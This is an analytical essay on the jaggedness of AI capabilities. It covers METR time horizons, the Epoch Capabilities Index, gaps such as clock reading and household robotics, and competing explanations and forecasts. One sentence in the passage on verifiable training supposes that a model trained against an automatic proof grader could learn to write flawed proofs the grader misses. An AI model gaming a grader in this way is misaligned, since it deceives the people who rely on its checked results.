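The calculated 80% horizon for October is 16 minutes, close to Naam's 12, so Naam seems to have read OpenAI's data correctly. But the choice of 80% matters a lot, because the 50% horizon is eight times as long. Over seven months, the 80% horizon barely moved, while the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6. That is a doubling about every five months, which is faster than METR's original trend.

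Both horizons are estimated from the same four numbers. Agents improved most on longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success rates against task length, so the curve reaches 80% only at much shorter tasks. Naam is therefore right that the length of task a researcher can safely delegate without checking has grown slowly. Someone who checks the work and can discard failures has gained much more. These estimates are rough because the 80% horizon lies far outside the range of the data and all four numbers may reflect changes in what researchers delegate.

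We would expect a flat curve if many tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length. A researcher may give an unclear instruction, ask for something impossible or forget to give the agent access to a file. If 30% of delegated tasks fail for such reasons, agents would succeed at about 66% of the shorter workable tasks and 50% of the longer ones, and their 80% horizon on workable tasks would be about 1 hour 17 minutes. If only 10% fail that way, the horizon would be 26 minutes. Unworkable tasks could explain a large part of the gap if they are common enough, but OpenAI would have to count them to settle the question. METR's tests contain few of them because METR wants tasks that people can complete.

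### The human side of the comparison

A time horizon also depends on how long people take to do the tasks, and METR's human times are uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in its January 2026 set that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. For that reason, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 should not be taken literally.

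In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how much such errors could matter and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves changed more. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, would make them 28% to 47% longer. If the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, still far less than a factor of 33.

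A more promising explanation is that METR's and OpenAI's task times refer to different people. METR's human times mostly come from skilled people who are new to the project. When METR tried some of its own programming tasks for the 2025 paper, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. OpenAI's times, estimated by a researcher or by an AI program from the researcher's conversation, may be for someone who already knows the code. A task estimated at two hours might then take an outsider 10 hours or more. If the same gap applied to all of OpenAI's tasks, Naam's ratio of 33 would shrink to between about 2 and 7.

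OpenAI does not specify whose time it is estimating, so this remains a conjecture. Even if it is correct, it only partly justifies the forecasts, because a company deciding whether to replace an experienced employee needs to know how long the task would take that employee, not a newcomer.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

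Naam's internal horizons of 9 and 12 minutes fall in the flat region. If OpenAI's tasks behave like METR's, a slight change in the success rate could move the 80% horizon from a few minutes to half an hour, which would cut the ratio from 33 to about 13. Naam's multipliers are too uncertain to show exactly how far benchmark performance exceeds performance on real work, though benchmark performance remains higher after nearly every correction.

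### Faster progress with short horizons

AI may greatly speed up AI research even if its time horizon in daily work is short. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the company's internal data and found that its models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration.

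This was not a controlled experiment, and outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The 1.9 also comes from benchmarks, so Naam's objection applies to it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, still takes the assessment as a sign that AI could be doing most AI research within about a year. That forecast assumes research judgment will improve as quickly as coding has, or that it won't matter much.

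If agents can't do the work that requires judgment, people may become the bottleneck. OpenAI argued in September that as automation progresses, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' time and limit the overall pace. If agents made half of a project ten times faster and left the other half unchanged, the project would take 55% of the original time, a speed-up of only 1.8 times. Even if agents finished their half instantly, the speed-up would only reach 2 times, and researchers would be spending all their time on the tasks that agents do worst.

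## How much of a model's results one general score explains

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the basis of the 26.7-hour forecast in Naam's comparison, gives each model a single score. If models that do well on one test also do well on most others, that score describes a model accurately, and the model's unevenness is the part of its results that the score doesn't explain.

### How the ECI works

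Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method because different models have often taken different tests. Their data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. To put all the models on one scale, they gave each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α:

expected score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

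Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Rasch model, σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. As capability goes from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

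A computer program chooses all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the expected scores are as close as possible to the real ones. A test counts as difficult if models that do well on other tests get low scores on it, so nobody decides in advance which tests are hard. The units are arbitrary, because adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On this scale, it puts Claude Fable 5 at 161, with a likely range of 158 to 169.

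Scores near 50% give the most precise estimates of a model's capability. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of the index. A score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4, because the curve of score against ECI is almost flat there.

### A model that falls below its predicted score

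A hypothetical model has a capability score of 150, based on dozens of test results. The table compares its predicted and actual scores on four of those tests.

| Test | Difficulty | Slope | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 140 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| Coding tasks | 148 | 0.10 | 55% | 53% |
| Mathematics problems | 155 | 0.12 | 35% | 37% |
| Picture puzzles | 145 | 0.20 | 73% | 30% |

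For the picture puzzles, the formula predicts a score of σ(0.20 × (150 − 145)) = σ(1), or 73%. The model scored 30%, which is 43 percentage points lower, a gap that statisticians call a residual. The formula gives 30% for a capability of 145 + ln(0.30 / 0.70) / 0.20, or about 141, so on this test the model performs like one that is nine points less capable.

Real models with nearly the same general score can also differ widely on a single test. Epoch AI gives Claude Opus 4.5 an ECI of 152 and OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro an ECI of 151, but on a set of chess puzzles, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 14% and GPT-5 Pro solved 48%. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope, we would expect a gap that large between models about eight ECI points apart.

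### How closely benchmark scores agree

The formula usually explains more of the variation between models than it does for chess. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues found that it explained 81% on average. The other 19% includes the effects of different prompts and agent programs, as well as real unevenness in the models' abilities.

Capability estimates from the same formula also predicted METR's time horizons, which were not among the 38 benchmarks. The estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while the median single benchmark explained 62%. METR's horizons are now an input to the ECI, so repeating this check with the current index would be partly circular.

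A simpler approach compares how two tests rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. For 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* reports a median correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between tests in different categories. Squaring 0.68 gives 0.46, so ranks on a coding test typically account for a little under half of the variation in ranks on, say, a mathematics test.

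These correlations are probably higher than they would be among models released around the same time. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, and its data on METR's time horizons covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5. Similarly, vocabulary and arithmetic scores would correlate strongly among children aged 4 to 18 because the older children would do better on both tests.

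### How much one component explains

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model, called the first component. Its share of the total variance measures how well one number could summarize the differences between models. If *k* tests all correlate with each other at *r*, the share is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*. For 15 tests and a correlation of 0.73, Epoch AI's overall median, the share is about 75%.

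Published estimates of how much one general score explains vary. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that it explained 90% of the variance in results for 19 models on five tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and coding. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found 79.4% for a recent group of leading models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method, factor analysis, and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

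Broader or less common sets of tests have given lower figures. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which also covered video and computer use, the first component explained about half the variance. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 models cognitive tests like those psychologists give people, and the share was 39%. For people, Krakauer gives a typical range of 40% to 60%. The studies used different models and handled missing scores differently, so the choice of tests may not be the only reason the figures vary.

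Krakauer also suggests that models have become more specialized. On four benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024 onward, when reasoning models appeared. But the second group has only four models, so this is very weak evidence.

### The dimension that separates model families

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis was only borderline significant. Models with high values on it were relatively good at operating computers and doing simulated office work, but relatively weak at understanding video, judging physical situations in pictures and solving the hardest mathematics problems. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI calls this dimension "Claudiness."

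Ho and colleagues saw similar differences in their residuals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash fell short. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tested the idea on a larger table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks by hiding some of the scores and predicting them from the others. The predictions were most accurate with two dimensions, one for general capability and one for a model's relative strength in certain domains. The second dimension may partly reflect how much each model was trained on the kind of task in a benchmark.

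Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and recalculates a model's capability from the mathematics or software tests alone. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude scored above their general ECI in software engineering and below it in mathematics, although Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within a point of it in mathematics.

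These separate indexes only compare a model with other models. We can't use them to judge whether AI as a whole is better at software than at mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the method makes both indexes rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

A strong first component doesn't prove that models have one underlying ability, because benchmark scores would look much the same under either of two explanations that Epoch AI describes. In the "deep" explanation, a single ability governs results on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves all of those results. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced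 mathematics.

Psychologists have a similar dispute about people. As Krakauer explains, they agree that people's scores on different mental tests correlate, but disagree about whether a single mental capacity causes the correlation.

### Tests missing from the ECI

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 tests in the current index, including GPQA Diamond, OSWorld, FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Verified. The list does not have ClockBench or any test of household robots. Ho and colleagues thought their earlier set of 38 tests was probably biased toward areas such as mathematics and reasoning.

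Robots would be difficult to add to the ECI, which covers only models with at least four benchmark scores. A program trained to control the BEHAVIOR robot can't take a science exam. A general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Astra could do both, but it would need other software to move the robot.

Clock reading would be easier to add, but it would fit poorly. In Epoch AI's data, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have ECIs of 155.1, 155.6 and 156.2, too close to separate reliably. Their ClockBench scores were 32.2%, 8.9% and 50.6%. Clock scores have risen with general capability over the years, but the ECI would have been almost no help in predicting how well each of these three models read clocks.

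Leaving out tests like clock reading makes one general score seem to explain more of a model's results than it does. Among the 15 tests that correlate at 0.73, the first component explains 75% of the variance. Adding five tests that correlate with neither those 15 nor each other would lower the share to 56% with no change in the models. Clock reading is not completely unrelated to the other tests, so its effect would be smaller, and one extra test among 59 would barely matter. Adding a group of tests on dials, gauges and physical tasks could lower the share considerably.

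### Differences between models and differences from people

Correlations and components describe how models differ from each other, so a strong general factor doesn't show whether models as a group have different strengths and weaknesses from people.

In an invented example, three models and a person take a science test with a difficulty of 130 and a clock test with a difficulty of 160. Both tests have a slope of 0.1.

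| Test-taker | Science questions | Clock reading |
|---|---|---|
| Model with capability 130 | 50% | 5% |
| Model with capability 140 | 73% | 12% |
| Model with capability 150 | 88% | 27% |
| Person | 30% | 90% |

One number per model accounts perfectly for all six of the models' scores, and the models rank in the same order on both tests. But every model is much better at science than at reading clocks, while the opposite is true of the person.

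The formula counts a weakness that all the models share as difficulty of the clock test, so the weakness doesn't show in their capability scores. Principal component analysis also misses it, because it first subtracts the average score on each test. To fit the person's scores, the formula would need two different capabilities, about 122 for the science test and 182 for the clock test.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab got a similar result when it added groups of people to Ho and colleagues' data as if they were models. With all the benchmarks included, average people were rated more capable than experts in their own fields. The formula treats a high score on a test that is hard for models as a sign of great capability, and most of the average people's scores were on common-sense tests, which were easy for them but hard for models. On SimpleBench, for example, they scored 83.7%.

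The lab then removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, and the groups fell into the expected order, from average people to top performers. That makes the scale more sensible for technical work but removes the tests on which people and models differ most. Missing data also partly explained the original result, because the lab had no scores for average people on the hardest tests. When it filled some gaps with estimates, most expert groups moved back above average people, although average people still ranked too high.

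*CogBattery* also found that two measures of working memory had a correlation of 0.32 in people but only 0.08 in models, even though the models' scores on each were very consistent. Doing well on one measure was therefore a weaker predictor of doing well on the other in models than in people.

Some tasks that are hard for people are also hard for AI models. *The Shared Word* (2026) compared people and models on 200 Dutch word puzzles, with three human judgments for each. Aya Expanse 32B solved 46.8% of the puzzles that people got right all three times and 17.8% of those they got wrong all three times. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the puzzles that people got wrong all three times, and the researchers found no single reason why.

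*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) examined a different task, grading schoolchildren's short answers, and found that difficulty for humans did not explain difficulty for AI. It measured human difficulty by how often human graders disagreed, which may reflect an unclear grading guide more than a hard question. This makes the result weaker evidence than it seems that humans and AI find different questions hard.

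### People as the yardstick

Some of the unevenness comes from measuring AI against people. The AI Index's main chart divides AI scores by the human baseline, so people appear as a flat line and only AI can look jagged. Dividing human scores by the best model's score in the Index makes people look jagged instead, at 87% on GPQA Diamond and 179% on ClockBench.

On this view, models and people have different profiles of ability, and whether one of them looks uneven depends on the chosen reference point. Krakauer proposes speaking of the dimensions of intelligence, so that animals and machines can be good at different tasks without any of them being the standard. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* advises people who grade with AI not to assume that the answers they find difficult will also be difficult for it.

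Individual people are uneven too. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists GPQA Diamond scores of 81.2% for experts in the question's field and 21.9% for skilled people who have or are studying for PhDs in other fields. The benchmark's makers selected questions in a way that exaggerates this gap. Still, the flat human line in the Index combines different groups of people, and no single person would match it.

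The best reply is that most of the tasks people give to AI come from human work, and jobs combine tasks that one person can usually do. As the lab points out, someone who can solve a PhD-level chemistry problem can almost certainly answer a common-sense question about time or space, but this often isn't true of AI models. An employer who hires a chemist doesn't need to check whether the chemist can read a gauge. If an AI model can do the chemistry but misreads the gauge, somebody has to notice and take over that part of the job, so the difference from the human profile creates extra work.

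How much a model's weakness matters depends on how the work is organized. If a laboratory replaced its needle gauges with digital sensors, the model's weakness at reading them would no longer matter there. The pattern of human strengths and weaknesses is also a poor guide to the value of AI on tasks that people never did or could do only very slowly.

The objection also doesn't apply to unevenness that is visible without a human baseline. For example, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer PlanBench problems once researchers had disguised the wording.

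## Why AI capability is uneven

GPT-5's trouble with disguised planning problems must come from how AI models learn, since it has nothing to do with human standards. Most proposed explanations concern training: whether a computer can check the answers, how many examples the model has seen, and which skills its developers chose to work on. An older explanation, Moravec's paradox, is based on human evolution.

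### Tasks that AI can practice

Much of AI's recent progress comes from reinforcement learning in which a program determines which answers count as successful. *The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025) explains that this requires "verifiable" answers, which a fixed procedure can label right or wrong. Mathematics and code are the usual examples.

Karpathy (2025) says in *Verifiability* that AI can practice a task only if it can start again after each attempt, make a great many attempts, and have each one scored automatically. For other tasks, the model has to learn by imitation or rely on skills carrying over from other training. Karpathy therefore expected AI to improve rapidly at mathematics and code, perhaps beyond the level of top experts, and to lag in creative work, strategy and common sense.

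The mathematics results fit this well, since most models were better at short answers, which a computer can check, than at proofs. A computer can also check proofs written in Lean, so we would expect models to get better at proofs quickly once they could practice in it. The VP ≠ VNP proofs of November 2026 are consistent with that, though we can't tell from a finished proof how the company trained the model.

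Other findings fit this explanation less well. OpenAI's agents did far better at monitoring training runs than at writing complex inference code, even though code is supposed to be the favorable case because a program can check it. Other factors evidently also affect how hard a task is.

Clock reading is the clearest counterexample. A program can draw a clock showing any time, compare the model's answer with the right one and repeat this millions of times. The task meets all three of Karpathy's conditions, yet models were very bad at it in 2025.

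Simulated household chores meet two of the conditions, because the simulator can reset the scene and check whether the goals were met. But it runs so slowly that a robot program gets far less practice than a model solving equations.

By April 2026, Karpathy had added another factor to his explanation. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) attributes jaggedness to some combination of how verifiable a task is and how much labs care about it. He gives the example of chess, which GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5. According to Karpathy, OpenAI had added a large amount of chess data to the training, though some people took the improvement for general progress. In a post reproduced by traeai, he argues that expected revenue determines which skills companies train for.

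This explains the poor clock reading, since few customers pay for that skill. But it also makes the explanation harder to test, because outsiders rarely know what a company trained its model on and can always attribute a weakness to neglect after the fact. Karpathy also thinks that almost any task can be made checkable to some degree, for example by having several language models judge a piece of writing. If so, the quality of the checks is what matters. A model that practiced against the automatic grader for olympiad proofs could learn to write proofs with errors that the grader misses. O'Reilly warns that verification might be harder than training the models.

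Comparisons within one subject are more convincing than comparisons between subjects. For example, Karpathy tried to get models to simplify a small program for training language models, and they kept failing, although they could write much longer programs that worked. A program can easily check whether code runs, but not whether it is elegant. This example is one person's experience.

Another of Karpathy's contrasts is weaker because it partly reflects the age of the models. In a post that Willison quoted, Karpathy pointed out that OpenAI's best coding model could restructure a whole code base while ChatGPT's voice mode answered simple questions badly. Willison noted that the voice mode ran on a much older model.

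*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu, 2026) models developers' priorities mathematically. It treats the many small updates a model receives in training as a limited resource divided among skills. If most of this resource keeps going to a few skills, the gains must be uneven by at least a certain amount. Training one skill also takes away from others unless they have enough in common.

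Shu's theory predicts that the skills that receive most of the updates early in training will stand out later, and a company could check this prediction in advance. The theory also implies that more training with the same narrow aim will not necessarily even out a model's abilities, but that training directly for a neglected skill can revive it.

### The supply of examples

A simpler explanation is that models do well on tasks with many examples in their training data. This fits the two weakest results in the Index, since varied pictures of clocks and recordings of robots doing chores are both scarce. It would also explain why Grok 4 Heavy did much better on published olympiad problems than on new ones.

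The supply of examples and the ability to check answers are hard to separate, because a model that can check its answers can practice, and practice produces more examples. NVIDIA's robotics team, for instance, retrained its model on the model's own successful attempts. In two tasks that had only one of these advantages, the supply of examples was the better predictor of performance. Clock reading in 2025 was easy to check but lacked varied examples, and models were bad at it. Brainstorming is hard to check, but the web is full of similar writing, and GPT-4 was already good at it in 2023.

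People can learn from far fewer examples than AI models need. Margondai, Rader and colleagues note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while language models train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. A model can therefore fail at a task because it has seen too few examples, even when a person could learn the task from the same number.

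Tasks designed to be unfamiliar should show this most clearly. In ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts and took a median of 2.2 minutes, according to Margondai and colleagues. The leading AI systems scored under 5% when the test came out in 2025. These results show how large the gap between people and AI could be when neither had practiced, though they don't indicate how current models perform.

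### Moravec's paradox

In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. His explanation, quoted in Normal Tech's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, is that a billion years of evolution shaped the parts of the brain that handle perception and movement, so we use them without effort and don't notice how difficult their work is. Moravec argued that abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and seems very difficult only because we are still bad at it.

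The Index's headline findings seem to illustrate uneven capability well, with AI strong at science and mathematics but weak at reading clocks and doing housework. Toner gives a similar example from 2024, when models that answered about half of the GPQA questions correctly struggled to tell whether two lines crossed once or twice.

Normal Tech objects that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox. A fair test would take a broad sample of tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for AI. Researchers instead concentrate on tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, which make good research problems, and on tasks that are hard for people and easy for AI, which make useful products. They give little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. When these are left out, the remaining tasks will seem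 to fit the paradox.

The same objection applies to the Index's headline findings, which Stanford HAI picked partly for their contrast. But Normal Tech's own examples show that it can be hard to classify tasks as easy or hard for AI. It counts tic-tac-toe as easy, which is true for a program written to play it, but in 2024 Karpathy complained that leading language models made senseless moves in the game.

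Normal Tech also doubts that reasoning is easy for AI. The programs Moravec admired in the 1980s solved problems with fully specified rules, such as stacking blocks, and failed outside such closed settings. Open-ended reasoning needs common sense, which is supposed to be hard for AI. The weak research judgment of current agents supports this objection. Normal Tech goes further and calls superhuman AI reasoning a myth, but the proofs of November 2026 contradict that claim, at least in mathematics.

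A final objection is that a hard problem can quickly become an easy one. Computer vision was a standard example of Moravec's paradox until object recognition improved sharply around 2012. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind that advance in the 1980s but lacked the graphics processors to use them.

Similarly, a small specialized network could read most real clocks correctly in 2021, so the task is not inherently beyond computers. Clock reading is also an odd example of an evolved skill because children have to learn it, although it relies on much older abilities, such as finding lines and judging angles.

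Robots fit Moravec's explanation better, because handling objects is a skill that evolved long ago. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, was better at planning a chore than at grasping the objects. But a shortage of training examples would also explain this weakness. Driving helps distinguish the two explanations, because it relies on vision, which also evolved long ago, but produces plenty of recordings. Driverless cars are far ahead of household robots, which favors the second explanation, though there is also much less to control in a car.

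### Gans's model of scattered knowledge

The economist Gans works out what follows if a model's knowledge covers some things and everything in between has to be estimated. Gans does not try to explain why a model is weak at clocks and strong at chemistry.

Tasks can be modeled as points on a line, with similar tasks close together. In this model, each task's correct answer is a number that varies randomly along the line, a pattern called Brownian motion. The variance of the difference between two answers equals the distance between the tasks, so answers tend to differ more when tasks are farther apart.

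The AI model knows the correct answer at certain points scattered at random. If there are λ of them per unit of length, the average gap between neighbors is 1/λ. For a task inside a gap, the model draws a straight line between the known answers at either end and reads off the value. This is the best available guess, but it can be wrong. In a gap of length *X*, the expected squared error at a distance *d* from one end is:

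error = *d*(*X* − *d*) / *X*

The error is zero at both ends, where the model has the answer, and greatest in the middle, where it is *X*/4. Over the whole gap, *d* averages *X*/2 and *d*² averages *X*²/3, so the average error is (*X*²/2 − *X*²/3) / *X*, or *X*/6.

Long gaps have larger errors and contain more tasks. A random task is four times as likely to fall in a particular gap of length 8 as in one of length 2. When the known points are randomly scattered, gaps of length *x* occur with density λe^(−λ*x*). Weighting each gap by its length gives the density for the gap around a random task, λ²*x*e^(−λ*x*), which has a mean of 2/λ.

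This result also has a shorter derivation. The nearest known points to the left and right of a random task are each 1/λ away on average, so the gap containing the task has an average length of 2/λ, twice that of a typical gap. The average error is a sixth of 2/λ, or 1/(3λ). Using the typical gap length instead would give only 1/(6λ).

Users don't necessarily meet twice as many errors as benchmarks report, because a benchmark whose tasks resemble a random sample of what users ask already gives long gaps their proper weight. A benchmark understates the errors users meet when it draws too many of its questions from areas the model knows well, as it might if they came from textbooks or famous exams.

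Users suffer less from a model's gaps if they can see where the gaps are. Let *q* be the level of error at which using the model is no better than not using it. People who must use the model for every task or none should use it only if *q* is at least 1/(3λ), and at exactly that threshold they gain nothing on average. By Gans's formula, someone at the same threshold who knew the error on each task and skipped those where it exceeded *q* would get about a third of the value of an error-free model.

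### What the model implies about scaling

Gans represents scaling (larger models and more data) as an increase in λ. Doubling λ halves the average gap and the average error, and performance doesn't get worse on any task. But the gap around a random task is still twice as long as the average gap. Gans uses this constant ratio to explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores rise.

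More optimistically, the same assumptions also imply that adding known points nearly eliminates failures for a user with a fixed standard, even though relative unevenness stays the same. If the user's tolerance *q* equals the current average error, the error exceeds *q* on nearly two in five tasks. With twice as many known points, it does so on about one in eight, and with ten times as many, on fewer than one in 100,000.

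That result assumes that known points are equally dense everywhere, which is unrealistic. Gans notes that regions with less coverage can stay hard even when the model as a whole is very large. Spacing the same number of points evenly instead of randomly would make every gap 1/λ long and halve the average error, so filling the widest gaps can reduce error as much as doubling the number of points.

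GPT-5's difficulty with disguised planning problems is consistent with the idea that a model makes more errors the further a task is from what it has learned. But GPT-4.1 had more difficulty with thin clock hands than with distorted dials, so tasks that seem similar to people may be very different for a model. That would explain why users find the failures so hard to predict.

### An experiment with a two-layer task

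*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) studies unevenness in networks small enough to test thoroughly. In each round, a network sees a "board" with four weights placed in five slots. The lower layer of the task is to add up the weights in each slot, and the upper layer is to predict what kind of board comes next.

Only the first slot matters for the prediction. A total of 1 or less makes the board low, 2 or more makes it high, and anything in between makes it neutral. A high board turns on a hidden switch, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. When the switch is on, the next board has a one-half chance of being high and a one-quarter chance each of being low or neutral. When it is off, the chances of high and low are swapped. The prediction after a neutral board therefore depends on the boards that came before it.

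Tsiokos trained networks only on the prediction. Their average error was at most 0.0003 bits, well below the passing threshold of 0.01. But on the worst of 576 specially constructed histories, the predicted probabilities were about as wrong as if the network had the switch in the wrong position. Such histories can be too rare to affect the average. The longest ones end in eight neutral boards, and a run of eight has a probability of (1/4)⁸, or about one in 65,000.

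Tsiokos tested what the networks had learned about adding by using probes, simple programs that estimate a quantity from a network's internal state. The probes read the first slot's total correctly on 97% to 98% of boards. For the other slots, accuracy fell from 24–37% before training to 5–10% after. In another version of the task, where the prediction could depend on any slot, the probes read all five totals correctly 88% to 95% of the time. After training, a total seems to be easy to read only if the prediction depends on it.

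In later runs, Tsiokos tested all 24,435 combinations of totals. Three networks misidentified the kind of board 473 times between them, and in 433 of those cases the first-slot total was within one-twelfth of a boundary. More practice on boundary cases did not reliably fix this.

Tsiokos then changed one thing at a time while keeping the training data the same:

- Some networks had also learned to output the totals, but the part that made the prediction could not use that output. Connecting the two cut the misread boards from between 331 and 725 per network to between 39 and 117.
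- Networks that received the exact totals as plain numbers misread 10 to 317 boards. Those that received the same totals with a separate input for each possible value misread at most two.
- A network that had learned to add perfectly lost much of that skill after a single training update aimed only at the prediction. Of 1,555 test cases, it got 393, 5 and 518 right in three runs.

Gaps in the training data can't explain these differences, because the data did not change. A network can learn something and still fail to use it, or lose it while learning something else. Even the networks that received the exact totals did not always pass, and Tsiokos could not fully explain why.

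Large language models may not fail for the same reasons. These networks had only about 40,000 parameters, or adjustable numbers, and Tsiokos ran each condition just three times on one family of tasks. A language model trains on an enormous variety of text, so it may be closer to the version in which every slot mattered. Tsiokos also largely prevented the networks from losing their ability to add by continuing to train them on both adding and predicting. They still got at least 24,419 of the 24,435 boards right.

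However, GPT-4.1 relies on thickness to tell clock hands apart, which suggests that, like Tsiokos's networks, it may have learned only as much as its training required. More generally, a model with a very low average error can still fail completely on rare cases, which is a reason to test them on purpose.

### The dispute over whether the gaps will close

One view is that general progress will close the gaps. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that models have improved predictably with more computation and data for six years, and that abilities missing from one generation have appeared in the next. It recommends retesting every failure on each new model. Margondai and colleagues likewise describe the human advantage as shrinking "benchmark by benchmark." On GAIA, for example, GPT-4 with plugins scored 15% in 2023, about a fifth of the best score in the 2026 Index.

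The writer Tomas Pueyo adds that human ability stays roughly fixed while AI ability grows. AI may always be worse at some tasks than at others, but this won't matter much if it outperforms the best humans even at its weakest tasks.

In *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 essay in One Useful Thing, Mollick predicts that jaggedness will remain a big part of AI. One reason is that language models don't permanently learn from new tasks as they work, and this may prove harder to fix than companies expect. AI could then become superhuman in many areas without ever being able to do everything people do.

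Mollick also argues that a small weakness can hold up an entire job. In one study, GPT-4.1 helped researchers redo 12 systematic reviews of medical research in two days, work that would normally take one person about 12 years. But it could not open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data, so a person still had to step in. This obstacle looks more like a lack of access than a lack of ability, since current agents can send emails. Other obstacles have nothing to do with AI. Clinical trials, for example, still need patients and time, however quickly AI finds promising drugs.

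According to Mollick, AI progress comes in sudden jumps because companies concentrate on whatever is holding their systems back. Mollick calls such a weakness a "reverse salient," a term from the historian Thomas Hughes. For example, AI could already summarize material for presentations, but it suddenly became much better at making them when Google's image generator became good enough to draw whole slides. Mollick expects each jump to leave new gaps where people are still needed.

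Karpathy leans toward the view that gaps close when developers target them. Models used to miscount the letters in "strawberry," and companies patched that. In April 2026, leading models could still advise someone to walk to a car wash 50 meters away, which would leave the car at home. Karpathy sees nothing fundamental that prevents models from improving their poor taste in code and says that "the labs just haven't done it yet."

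In an October 2025 talk, Toner gives four reasons to expect AI capability to remain uneven. Some tasks are hard to check, such as business strategy, where results may take years to appear. Some depend on context that is hard to put into a prompt. For example, a colleague of Toner's who manages grants at a university has to know which guidance is out of date and whom to call for an exception. Some tasks involve adversaries who try to trick the AI, and some are physical or depend on hands-on experience.

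Toner stresses that AI may still surpass people at most or all things in the long run. Some people expect the remaining gaps to close once AI can do AI research, and Toner grants that they might be right. But she argues that the order in which abilities arrive, and the time between them, will shape what happens in the meantime.

These positions overlap more than they seem to. Pueyo and Mollick could both be right if AI stays uneven but its weakest points keep rising, as Gans's model implies. They disagree about how soon those weak points will reach the level a job requires. Some of Toner's reasons concern the workplace more than the AI model. For example, an AI model that reads every document perfectly still can't account for an exception that nobody wrote down.

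### Evidence that could settle it

The most useful evidence on whether general progress closes gaps, or only targeted work does, would come from weaknesses that no developer has tried to fix. These should shrink with the rest if general progress is enough, and otherwise persist until someone draws attention to them. Researchers could write unusual tests, keep both the questions and the topics private, and run them on every new model for several years.

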